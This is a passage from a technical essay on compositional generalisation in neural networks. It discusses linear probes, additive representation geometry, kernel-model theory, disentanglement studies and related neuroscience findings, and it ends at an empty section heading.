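Neuroscientists make the same distinction in brain recordings. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines a brain area's representation of a variable as *abstract* if a linear decoder trained under some conditions also works under others. This is the blue-square test applied to neurons. The paper also computes a *parallelism score*, which measures how consistent the direction from one value of the variable to the other is across conditions. For colour,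 the score would be 1 in a parallelogram and 0 in the tetrahedron.

They recorded neural activity from two monkeys whose correct response to an image depended on which of two unannounced sets of rules was in force. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions could read the current rule set from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder trained on only some conditions performed at chance on the rest. Just before the image appeared, the rule set was in an abstract format in all three brain areas they studied, meaning that a decoder trained on some conditions also worked on others. Before errors, this transfer between conditions was weaker than usual, while ordinary decoding did not differ significantly. This suggests that the monkeys' behaviour depended on the format of the information as well as its presence, although this correlation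 cannot establish the cause.

Another pair of monkeys performed a different task equally well with different neural codes. Each visual cue signalled whether to repeat the previous choice or switch. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, found that while the cue was on the screen, one monkey's neurons represented its shape in an abstract format, while the other's represented the rule in an abstract format. The rule was also decodable in the first monkey, but a decoder for it did not transfer to new conditions. The monkeys' reaction times differed in a matching way, which the researchers noticed only after the recordings prompted them to look again.

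Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could read nearly all of these divisions from the last hidden layer almost perfectly. But decoders performed better than chance on digits left out of their training only for the two divisions the network had learned to report. High decoding accuracy therefore did not show that a decoder would generalise to new digits.

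Real networks often fall between the extremes of the four-class example. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, created 18 classes of simple images by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline. They trained linear probes on the activations of five networks, including an ImageNet classifier and two versions of CLIP. In the harder setting, a layout probe was trained on only three classes, which differed only in layout. Probes were more than 99% accurate on the classes they were trained on and about 75% on unseen ones, where guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for outline. Probes trained on 15 of the 18 classes did better on the unseen ones.

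So the direction for "vertical" was partly the same for ovals as for rectangles, and more varied examples helped the probe find the part that stayed constant. Uselis and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that, as they trained networks on more of the possible combinations, factors became decodable well before the activations became additive.

### Whether similarity is enough

The code with a faint additive part has the right pattern of similarity but fails on the blue square because the similarities are too weak. One could argue that strong similarity would be enough, much as Niklasson and van Gelder did in 1994 when they defended neural networks against Fodor and Pylyshyn. They argued that a network can use a familiar word in a new position if earlier tasks have already given that word an internal vector similar to those of other words.

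Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, examined this defence with the inference from "John painted the chair red" to the colour of the chair. Suppose a network learned the names of colours in an earlier task and represents them all with the same small group of units. Training on a few colours then sets the weights for the others as well. A linear network with $m$ units for the sentence and $n$ for the colour has $(m+n)n$ weights, so that number of independent examples is enough, however many colours there are.

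People who hear that John painted the chair mango can answer "mango" when asked its colour. The network has learned "mango" as a fruit, so its vector may lie in units whose weights were not trained on the chair task. In that case, nothing the network has learned about red and blue chairs applies to mango ones.

A defender can reply that the network has learned to name both colours and fruits, so their vectors have something in common. Phillips answers with "aka", the Japanese word for red. English speakers who have never heard it can still repeat it as the chair's colour, and no earlier task can have made its vector similar to any other. If the defender points out that "aka" consists of familiar letters, the network would still have to practise with other unfamiliar words in that position first, whereas people would not.

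A more promising reply is that the sentence supplies the similarity. Bodén and Niklasson proposed a network that adjusts the vector for a new word until it fits its context, so that the vector for "aka" comes to resemble the vectors for colour words. Phillips accepts that this might work, but notes that the vector for "aka" starts out random. The network would therefore succeed because of how it uses the context, and the similarity would be a result of processing the sentence correctly.

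Phillips's other example is meant to show that no fixed similarities could be enough. In *transverse patterning*, a person learns that A leads to B, B to C and C to A, with new shapes in each round. Once people know the pattern, they can work out the rest from a single pair, such as "triangle leads to square". Square then leads to circle if the third shape is a circle, or to pentagon if it is a pentagon. The similarity between a triangle and a square is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the answer. One solution is to place the three shapes at equal angles around a circle and let the network's weights rotate each one by 120 degrees. The weights then encode the relation, whatever the shapes are. Phillips does not claim that a network would reliably learn this.

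The argument applies to networks that keep their weights fixed during the test and generalise by similarity to their training inputs. It also depends on the assumption that people generalise after one pair. Phillips infers this from their perfect performance, after a few rounds, on a harder task of the same kind.

The wider dispute over compositional generalisation continues. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points to *meta-learning*, in which training on many small tasks makes a network better at learning new ones. Meta-learning can help a network handle familiar inputs in new contexts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that networks do not represent constituents by default. A network that infers "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" need not also infer "Ann introduced someone to Claire".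 These positions are compatible, since training may produce an ability that the architecture does not guarantee.

### What composition needs

Phillips concedes that similarity may be enough when the new item belongs to a familiar category. The blue-square test is easier still, because the probes were trained on both blue things and squares. For them to work, blue must make the same contribution to a square's activation as to a circle's, but it need not resemble red. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts that Fodor and Pylyshyn set a similar condition for language: shared parts explain why sentences are related in meaning only to the extent that the parts mean the same thing in each context. Additive structure is a version of this condition for vectors.

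Additivity would not solve the mango problem. Even if the activation for a mango-coloured chair were exactly the sum of a chair vector and a mango vector, a readout that had never been trained on the mango direction would have no useful weights for it. Phillips proposes binding the new word to its role with an outer product, from which a network can recover any vector, including unfamiliar ones.

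For new combinations of familiar values, then, the third premise of the argument against classifiers should read:

A classifier can handle unseen combinations of familiar factor values only if, at least approximately, each activation is a sum of vectors, one for each of the input's factor values, and the vectors for different factors are at right angles.

The second premise must change too, to the claim that trained classifiers lack additive structure. Whether neural collapse supports that claim depends on the labels. If every colour-shape pair has its own label, complete collapse gives an equidistant code, which is not additive. If the labels name only the kind of object, complete collapse removes colour from the activations, leaving no colour information to combine. But if the network has separate outputs for colour and shape, the code can be perfectly additive even when the colours are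 equally far apart and so are the shapes.

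## Is additive structure enough for compositional generalisation?

Additive structure is enough in the ideal case. *Beyond Decodability* (Uselis et al., 2025) proves that exactly additive activations allow perfect generalisation to new combinations from very little training data. But real activations are only roughly additive, some tasks require more than naming an attribute, and later layers may process the activations before the output. A theory by Lippl and Stachenfeld (ICLR 2025) covers all three complications for networks whose activations stay fixed while a readout is trained.

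### Learning from a fixed code

A *kernel model* turns each input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ by a rule that training does not change, and learns only a linear readout of that vector. A linear probe on frozen activations is an example. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, it can only add multiples of the training vectors to them, so the trained readout has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

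where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $a_i$ are learned numbers. The *kernel* $K$ is simply the similarity matrix with inner products as entries. The output for a new input is therefore a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation *compositionally structured* if the similarity $K(x,x')$ between two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. With two factors, the similarity matrix contains only three distinct numbers: $\kappa_2$ for identical inputs, $\kappa_1$ for inputs that share one value and $\kappa_0$ for inputs that share none. Orange therefore cannot be closer to red than to blue. The researchers chose this restriction so that a model cannot handle a new combination merely because one of its factor values resembles another. An infinitely wide layer of random weights changes the three numbers but preserves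 this structure.

Suppose that blue squares are missing from training. No training input shares both values with a blue square, so each similarity is either $\kappa_0$ or $\kappa_1$, and the output is

$$f(\text{blue square}) = \kappa_0\sum_i a_i + (\kappa_1-\kappa_0)\Big(\sum_{i\text{ blue}} a_i + \sum_{i\text{ square}} a_i\Big)$$

Apart from a constant, this is a number for "blue" plus a number for "square". The output for a training input has an extra term, because that input is also similar to itself. The extra term is specific to one pair of values, and it lets the model fit any training labels unless the code is purely additive.

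Theorem 4.2 of the paper extends this to any number of factors. The output for a new input is a sum of numbers, one for each value and each *conjunction* (combination of values) that the input shares with some training input. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. If large red things occurred in training but large red squares did not, the model can use a number for "large and red" when it classifies a large red square, but it has no number for "large, red and square".

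### Tasks that a sum can and cannot solve

*Symbolic addition* is one task that fits this form. Each input contains two symbols that stand for whole numbers from −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. The symbols are arbitrary, so the model has to learn from examples which number each one stands for. The target is a sum of one number per symbol, which is the form a kernel model can compute for a new pair. Naming the colour of a coloured shape also fits, with every shape contributing zero.

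*Transitive equivalence* does not fit. Six items belong to two hidden groups, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. The model learns from labelled pairs whether two items are equivalent, and should infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. Suppose that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, and that a positive output means "equivalent". A correct model would need

$$f_1(A)+f_2(C)>0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(F)>0,\quad f_1(A)+f_2(F)<0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(C)<0$$

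The two positive sums add up to $f_1(A)+f_1(D)+f_2(C)+f_2(F)$, and so do the two negative ones. The total would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of numbers works.

By contrast, a kernel model can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other. So it can solve only one of these two tasks, even though both look like transitive reasoning.

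Additive structure is therefore not enough for every kind of composition. A kernel model fails on the equivalence task even when the code separates the parts as cleanly as possible, with one neuron for each item in each position.

### The memorisation leak

Even on tasks that a sum can solve, a kernel model may find the wrong sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld trace this to what they call *salience*, which measures how strongly a code represents single values compared with whole conjunctions. With two factors, the salience of single values is

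$$S = \frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_0}{\kappa_2-\kappa_0}$$

Each of the two factors has salience $S$, and the conjunction has the remaining $1-2S$. In the code with one neuron each for red, blue, circle and square, the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, so $S$ is 0.5 and the conjunction has salience 0.

For symbolic addition, they trained models on every pair in which at least one symbol came from a chosen set of $p$ values. If the set contains only 0, for example, there are 17 training pairs and 64 test pairs. They proved that if the numbers average zero, both overall and within the chosen set, the model's output for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

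$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

To see where the formula comes from, take the symbol for 3. The readout can store its value once, as a contribution $u$ that applies in every pair, or separately for each of the $p$ training pairs that contain it, as a contribution $t$. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and a contribution needs larger weights if its part of the code is less salient. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write this cost out for a related task. Here it amounts to minimising

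$$\frac{u^2}{S} + p\,\frac{t^2}{1-2S} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad u+t=3$$

The solution, $u = 3m$, splits the value between $u$ and $t$, and the model loses the part in $t$ when the 3 appears with a new partner. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. A larger $p$ reduces the leak because all $p$ pairs share $u$, while the model has to store $t$ separately for each pair.

| Salience $S$ | $m$ for $p=1$ | Output for 3 + 4 | $m$ for $p=3$ | Output for 3 + 4 |
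|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Complete neural collapse with one class per combination gives the equidistant code, for which $\kappa_1 = \kappa_0$ and $S = 0$, as in the bottom row, though Lippl and Stachenfeld do not discuss neural collapse. That code and the additive code with orthogonal factors are the two ends of one scale. A network whose code lies between them generalises in part, and training on more combinations can partly compensate for the code's distance from the additive end.

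A largely additive code can still have a sizeable leak. With nine values per factor and $S = 0.4$, sums of factor vectors explain 83% of the variation in the activations ($R^2 = 0.83$), yet with $p = 1$ the outputs for new pairs are a third too small. This shrinkage does not itself cause errors in a classifier that only has to get the sign right, but it brings the scores closer to zero, so random variation between images is more likely to change their sign.

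### Depth, and the use of a conjunctive part

Random layers move a code towards the equidistant end. When the input to a ReLU network with random weights has a separate neuron for each value of two factors, $S$ falls from 0.5 at the input to about 0.43 after one wide layer, 0.38 after two and 0.34 after three. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that $S$ approaches zero as the number of layers grows. A readout from a very deep random network is therefore close to a lookup table, even if the input was perfectly additive. This result applies only to untrained layers, and training can move the code in either direction.

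A conjunctive part can be useful, because most rules have exceptions and a purely additive code cannot represent them. Cheng and Lippl study a ranking (A > B > C and so on) with one exception, in which a lower item beats a higher one. Their "conjunctivity factor" equals $1-2S$. At 0, the model learns the ranking but not the exception. At 1, it can memorise every training pair but infers nothing about new ones. Between these values, it can learn both the ranking and the exception, but if the code is too conjunctive or the penalty on large weights is too strong, the exception distorts the ranks of the items around it.

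They then fine-tuned four small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on rankings of sports teams and poker hands. The models generally scored above chance on new comparisons between items on the same side of the exception. On comparisons across the exception, some models did well and others were systematically wrong, which fits the theory.

### Shortcuts through the context

A kernel model may also find a sum that fits the training data for the wrong reason. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's *context-dependence* task, a cue determines which of two features matters, and each feature has six possible values. For example, suppose the features are colour and shape. If the cue is "colour", warm colours go left and cold colours go right. If it is "shape", rounded shapes go left and angular ones go right. In the hardest version, the training data contains no rounded shapes in cold colours.

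The theorem permits a solution. The model has seen every cue with every colour and every cue with every shape, so it can use numbers for conjunctions such as "cue is colour, and warm". But there is also a shortcut. Under the colour cue, two thirds of the training examples go left, and under the shape cue, two thirds go right. A purely additive readout can exploit this by giving +0.5 to the colour cue and −0.5 to the shape cue, +1 to warm and −1 to cold, and +1 to rounded and −1 to angular, where a positive total means "left":

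| | Cue "colour": correct answer | Score | Cue "shape": correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, rounded | left | 2.5 | left | 1.5 |
| warm, angular | left | 0.5 | right | −0.5 |
| cold, angular | right | −1.5 | right | −2.5 |
| cold, rounded (unseen) | right | 0.5 | left | −0.5 |

This readout classifies every training example correctly but gets every new input wrong. Other additive readouts that fit the training data get at least half of the new inputs wrong, because they must give the colour cue more weight than the shape cue, while the unseen shapes require the opposite.

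In simulations with many different codes, each kernel model got either all or none of the new inputs right. On the hardest version, a model succeeded only if pairs were highly salient compared with single values, so the more additive codes did worse. With only four of the nine cold-and-rounded combinations withheld, the cue alone predicted 56% of the training labels instead of 67%, and a much wider range of codes succeeded.

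A smaller shortcut affects the blue-square test, which Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse as "partial exposure". Shape alone predicts the colour of two of the three training classes. If the colour probe has no constant term, its score for the blue square is $2S^2/(1-2S^2)$. The score is 1 for an additive code but 0.47 at $S = 0.4$, where the memorisation leak alone would reduce it to 0.67.

### Tests on trained vision networks

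Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary vision networks on image versions of addition and context dependence. Each symbol became a category of images, such as handwritten sevens, and each input combined random images from the relevant categories in separate channels. They trained convolutional networks (ConvNets) on MNIST digits, and ResNets and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of ten repetitions, they assigned categories to symbols at random so that similarities between particular categories would not consistently help. The theorem does not strictly apply to these networks because every weight could change during training.

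Its main prediction nevertheless held. A sum of numbers for the values and conjunctions seen in training reproduced the networks' average outputs on new combinations well. In the addition task, these outputs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too close to zero.

The researchers also varied the salience by changing the distance between the two images. A ConvNet's filters combine neighbouring pixels, so they mix two digits more when the digits overlap. As expected, $S$ in an intermediate layer was lower for overlapping digits, and the outputs shrank more. Training on a larger set of values reduced the shrinkage. Adding fully connected layers to the ConvNet made generalisation worse. In the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance when only one or four of the nine combinations were missing, and worse than chance when all nine were missing. Accuracy below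 chance is a sign of a shortcut, since a network that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time.

The theory is less accurate about the size of the effects. In the ConvNets, $S$ changed substantially during training, and its initial value predicted which networks would shrink their outputs more, but not by how much. Distance had only a slight effect on the Vision Transformers. The results for the Vision Transformers and ResNets are also harder to interpret because neither fitted their training data perfectly.

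In one case, fully connected ReLU networks did not follow the formula at all. For $p=2$ the formula reduces to $m = 2S$, so any conjunctive part should shrink the outputs, whichever two values are in the set. But networks trained on all pairs containing −4 or 4 added every new pair correctly, while those trained on all pairs containing −2 or 2 were correct only for numbers between −2 and 2. The networks interpolated better than they extrapolated, a difference that would not arise from a code in which all values are equally dissimilar.

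### Why disentangled representations have a mixed record

The theory is relevant to an older disagreement about *disentangled* representations. In these, each factor has its own units, so changing the colour alters only the colour units. A perfectly disentangled representation is additive, and its factors are at right angles. Many researchers therefore expected disentanglement to produce compositional generalisation, but experiments gave conflicting results.

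In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 *variational autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled images without further assumptions. They also found no sign that later tasks need fewer examples when the codes are more disentangled. But their training sets contained every combination of factor values, so the experiment did not test new combinations.

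*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) withheld some combinations of factor values from training. The networks could reconstruct images of the withheld combinations when these covered only a small region, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. They failed when a whole range was missing, such as all squares in the right half of the image, even though training had included other shapes on the right and squares on the left. The degree of disentanglement made no difference. Even a decoder given the true factor values failed to draw the missing squares.

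Results were more favourable in one respect for the reverse task, reading factors from images. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott et al., 2021) compared 17 methods and over 2,000 models on predicting factor values that were outside the training range or in new combinations. Methods designed for disentanglement did worse overall than ordinary supervised training, but among those methods, models with more disentangled codes tended to perform better (correlation 0.63). The readout was almost perfect ($R^2 \geq 0.99$) when it was given perfectly disentangled codes for the test images as well as the training images.

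These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Naming a factor value is an additive task, so it should succeed with an ideal code, as it did for Schott and colleagues. A learned code can still fail if the network incorrectly encodes a combination it never saw in training. Drawing an image is usually not additive. For example, the picture of a square on the right is not the sum of a picture for "square" and a picture for "right".

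In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in separate units and trained them to draw a blurred spot there. The training set left out a region in the middle of the image but included every horizontal and every vertical position elsewhere. Given coordinates in the missing region, the networks drew several spots in the wrong places. Their output was approximately the sum of two images, one that depended on the horizontal coordinate and one on the vertical.

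This is the sum the theorem predicts for a kernel model, applied to each pixel. The correct brightness, however, is a product, because a pixel should be bright only if it is near both the right column and the right row. The networks had the coordinates in an additive code and added them where the task required multiplication. Liang and colleagues also found that successive layers increasingly mixed the two coordinates, especially in the missing region.

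Both remedies made the network represent each coordinate in the space of the image. One was a penalty that kept the first layer's pattern for each coordinate simple, and the other added training images of whole vertical and horizontal stripes. A network trained on stripes and a few spots could draw spots in the missing region, apparently because early layers produced the stripes and later ones computed where they crossed. The number of training images needed grew in proportion to the image's width, rather than roughly its cube as with spots alone.

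Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that the results also conflict because small differences in depth, nonlinearity or training combinations can decide whether a network takes a shortcut. Their own test on real disentangled models, 1,800 of the autoencoders from the 2018 study, only partly supports this. Linear readouts from these models were mostly conjunction-wise additive when averaged over many tasks, and none could systematically solve transitive equivalence. But the similarity between two images also depended heavily on which values they had, not just on how many they shared, and higher salience did not go with smaller errors. The theory explained which tasks these models could not solve, but not how well they did on the others.

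The question is still disputed. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (June 2026) counts the results of Schott, Montero, Liang and their colleagues as a challenge to the view that disentanglement is sufficient, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as still unclear. The kernel theory suggests that there is no general answer, because the same code can be ideal for naming colours, useless for judging equivalence and misleading when a cue determines which feature matters.

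### Networks that change their features

The theory keeps $\phi$ fixed, which is its largest omission. Training is *lazy* if the weights barely move from their starting values and the activations hardly change, and *rich* if the network learns new features. Very wide networks or large initial weights make lazy training more likely, and kernel theory applies to this kind of training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

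Rich training can overcome the restriction to sums. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on transitive equivalence. The networks failed on new pairs when the initial weights were large, as the theorem requires, but succeeded when they were a million times smaller. Rich training favours solutions with few distinct features, so a single unit came to respond to both (A, B) and (B, C). The most economical way to do this was with identical weights for A, B and C, so the unit also responded to (A, C). The network had made equivalent items similar, although nothing in the input marked them as equivalent. A ConvNet trained on pairs of digits also learned to generalise in this task, but only when the digits were far enough apart.

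Rich training has a similar advantage on other tasks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. After training on enough symbols, rich networks reached the best possible accuracy on new ones, while the accuracy of lazy networks depended much more on the number of input dimensions. In *Task Representational Dynamics for Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks*, Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito found that recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, could follow new combinations of familiar rules after rich training but not after lazy training.

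However, rich training does not remove every failure. In the context task, rich ReLU networks succeeded when one or four of the nine combinations were missing. When all nine were missing, they relied on the cue and failed, as many of the kernel models did.

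## Does compositional generalisation require additive structure?

A probe can name familiar colours and shapes in new combinations if the code is additive and its factors are orthogonal. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, linear readouts generalise reliably to new combinations only if the activations are exactly additive and the factors are orthogonal. How much this tells us about real networks depends on those conditions, one of which is very demanding.

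### What counts as reliable

Photographs often show a cat on a person but rarely a person on a cat. CLIP has to recognise the person in both cases with the same text vector, the one for "a photo of a person". Uselis and colleagues therefore treat the network up to its last activation as fixed, and ask what the activations must be like for a simple readout trained on only some combinations to work on all of them.

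A readout might succeed by luck on one training set, so the conditions refer to a whole family of permitted training sets:

- *Divisibility*: every combination has a region of activation space where the readout gives the right value for every factor.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set, the readout correctly classifies all combinations, including the missing ones.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

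The readout must also be linear, and it must come from gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

The theorem covers $k$ factors with two values each, which give $2^k$ combinations. It holds for either of two families of training sets. One family contains every set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half. The other contains every set made up of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in exactly one factor. For two colours and two shapes, both families consist of the four possible sets of three combinations. Each set leaves out a different combination, such as blue squares or red squares, so the network has to pass four versions of the blue-square test.

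Stability is the main assumption of the three, because it implies the other two when each readout fits its own training data. Every combination belongs to some permitted set, the readout trained on that set classifies it correctly, and stability means that all the other readouts make the same prediction. This gives transferability, which implies divisibility because a readout cannot classify every combination correctly if some have no region.

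### Why the activations form a rectangle

Under these conditions, each factor $i$ has two vectors $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ such that the activation of the combination $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ is

$$h_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad\text{with}\quad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \quad\text{for } i \neq j$$

For two colours and two shapes, this means the four activations are the corners of a rectangle. The proof for this case contains the main ideas of the general proof. Let $R_c$, $R_s$, $B_c$ and $B_s$ be the activations of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares.

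Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin readout, which gives the training examples nearest the boundary a score of exactly +1 or −1. If only one combination of a given colour appears in training, it is the nearest on its side of the colour boundary. For example, when blue squares are missing, blue circles are the only blue examples, so their colour score is exactly +1. Each of the four combinations is the only one of its colour in one of the four training sets. By stability, the readout is the same for all four sets, so both blue combinations always have a colour score of exactly +1 and both red combinations exactly −1. Similarly, the shape score is always exactly −1 for circles and +1 for squares.

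The weight vector $w$ of a maximum-margin readout points along the shortest line between the two classes, and that line is the vector $s = 2w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. When blue squares are missing, the line runs to $B_c$ from some point $y$ on the segment between $R_c$ and $R_s$. When red squares are missing, it runs from $R_c$ to some point $y'$ on the segment between $B_c$ and $B_s$. Since $w$ is the same in both cases,

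$$B_c - y = s = y' - R_c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y + y' = R_c + B_c$$

We apply the shape readout to both sides. The right side contains two circles, so its total score is −2. The points $y$ and $y'$ each lie between a circle and a square, so neither has a score below −1. Their total is −2 only if both are circles, so $y = R_c$ and $y' = B_c$. The step from red to blue is therefore $s$ for circles. The same argument with the other two training sets gives the same step $s$ for squares, so the four points form a parallelogram. Changing a circle into a square leaves the colour score unchanged, so that step is at right angles to $w$ and hence to $s$.

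The equidistant code fails at the first stage. The colour score for blue squares is +1 when the training set includes them and −1/3 when it doesn't.

### The converse, and how many factors fit

In the same two-valued setting, additive structure with orthogonal factors is also sufficient. Subtracting any red activation from any blue one gives the colour step plus a remainder at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem a red and a blue activation are closest when they differ only in colour. A training set that contains one such pair therefore yields the same colour readout as the full data. For each factor, the combinations form $2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ only in that factor, so any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations include both members of at least one pair. With ten factors, any 513 of the 1,024 combinations are enough, and so are 11 well-chosen ones.

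When each of $k$ factors has $n > 2$ values, one can still work out all the factor vectors of an additive code from $1 + k(n-1)$ suitable combinations. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 19 of the 100 combinations. One can then construct working readouts from the vectors, but Uselis and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training finds these readouts.

They also proved that the activations need at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Each two-valued factor contributes one flat boundary. In a plane, three straight lines create at most seven regions, but three such factors have eight combinations. In general, $k$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most

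$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. One of the CLIP models they studied has 512 dimensions, so linear probes can read at most 512 factors from it in all combinations.

The number of values per factor does not affect this bound, because the values can lie along a line. Suppose an object's size is a whole number $c$, and one entry of the activation is $c$. A linear readout can give size $j$ the score $2jc - j^2$, which equals $c^2 - (j-c)^2$ and is highest when $j = c$. For an object of size 3, the scores for sizes 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. A stricter readout, which gives every correct value one fixed score and every wrong value another, needs $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions. For 100 factors with ten values each, the minimum rises from 100 to 901.

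In simulations that optimised the activations directly, networks trained with cross-entropy usually needed close to $k$ dimensions to classify at least 99% of values correctly. Networks trained with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, like SigLIP's, typically needed about twice as many.

### How much depends on the conditions

Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. To see how much it adds, we can strengthen the additive part of the earlier code, which mixes an equidistant part with a faint additive one, until each shared attribute adds 1 to the inner product instead of 0.1. The colour and shape probes then classify the missing combination correctly in all four tests, but its score is only 0.2 in the right direction, compared with 1 when it is in the training set. The code is therefore transferable but not stable, and its $R^2$ is 0.86. Exact additivity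 follows only if we also require the readout to be as confident about combinations it was never trained on as about those it was.

Uselis and colleagues defend stability by showing that, without it, boundaries may pass arbitrarily close to the activations and retraining may redraw them completely. But in their counterexamples the factors need only be decodable, and readouts need not transfer. The counterexamples therefore don't show how far from additive a network could be and still pass every test.

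Passing only one of the tests implies even less. Suppose a code places red circles at (−1, −1), blue circles at (1, −1), red squares at (−1, 1) and blue squares at (3, 3). Probes trained without blue squares classify them correctly, but a shape probe trained without red squares classifies them as circles. The code's $R^2$ is 0.91, higher than that of the mixed code that passed all four tests. A benchmark that always withholds the same combinations, here blue squares, could not detect this failure.

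The theorem also holds the encoder fixed while the readout changes. In practice, developers train the encoder once, on a single dataset with its own gaps. If blue squares are missing from that dataset too, the theorem shows where their activation has to be for readouts to work reliably, but not whether training will put it there.

The restriction to two values per factor matters less, because any two values of a larger factor form a two-valued problem. But the necessity proof does not directly cover factors with more than two values, and Uselis and colleagues adopt the natural extension without proving it.

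A nonlinear readout could generalise compositionally without additive structure. Suppose that colour determines the direction of the activation and shape determines its length, with red circles at (1, 0), red squares at (3, 0), blue circles at (0, 1) and blue squares at (0, 3). The step from red to blue is three times as long for squares as for circles, so the code is not additive. A linear shape probe trained without blue squares classifies them as circles. A readout that measures length classifies them correctly, because their activations have length 3, like those of the red squares in training.

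Uselis and colleagues count fixed nonlinear layers as part of the encoder. If the next layer of this network computed length and direction, its output would be additive, and the theorem would apply there. The theorem therefore constrains only the layer on which the linear readout is trained. Earlier layers may represent combinations non-additively, and the theorem does not cover networks whose nonlinear layers are retrained for each task.

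### How additive existing models are

Exact additivity is an ideal, so the practical question is how close trained models come to it. Uselis and colleagues tested more than two dozen public models, including CLIP and SigLIP models as well as DINO models, which learn from images alone. The main test images came from three collections that vary several factors systematically. One, dSprites, shows simple shapes that differ in six respects, including colour, size and position, giving 180,000 combinations. The researchers trained one linear probe per factor on 10% of the combinations and tested the probes on withheld combinations.

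The trained models had a whitened $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A CLIP-type network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the images, and every trained model scored higher than this baseline on the same images. Sums of factor vectors therefore explain a good part of the variation, but far from all of it. The unexplained part was spread over many directions, so it does not come from one or two simple interactions between factors.

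Uselis and colleagues computed these $R^2$ values only within the directions that the probes use, to ignore whatever else the models represent. This makes the result depend on the probes. Probes trained on every combination would pick out the additive part of even a purely conjunctive code, so the code would have an $R^2$ of 1. Training the probes on 10% of the combinations largely avoids this. When they varied the share of combinations used for training, $R^2$ rose steeply only as the share approached 100%.

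The test for orthogonality was the average absolute cosine between centred factor vectors. For vectors of different factors, this was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a common size among these models, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the factors are close to orthogonal, but less so than random directions.

Vectors of the same factor had an average absolute cosine of 0.53 to 0.55. This is partly automatic, since the two centred vectors of a two-valued factor always point in opposite directions and so have an absolute cosine of 1. In a separate test with 80 nouns and 80 adjectives, the contrast between same-factor and different-factor pairs was much smaller. For one CLIP model, the averages were 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. The theorem does not require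 any such contrast.

Models with a higher $R^2$ classified unseen combinations more accurately on all three collections. The relationship persisted when the researchers trained the probes on anything from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. It flattened where accuracy was nearly perfect, especially on dSprites and MPI3D, a collection of photographs of objects. Since $R^2$ was well below 1 in most of these conditions, near-perfect accuracy does not seem to require near-perfect additivity.

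A correlation across models does not establish that additivity causes the better generalisation. The models differ in size, training data and objective, and a better-trained model might improve on both measures for separate reasons. Both measures also use the same probes. Uselis and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the trained probes with text vectors on two image collections, where they found the same trend. Establishing a cause would require changing how additive a network's activations are while leaving everything else about it unchanged.

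### Two networks that draw the same skull

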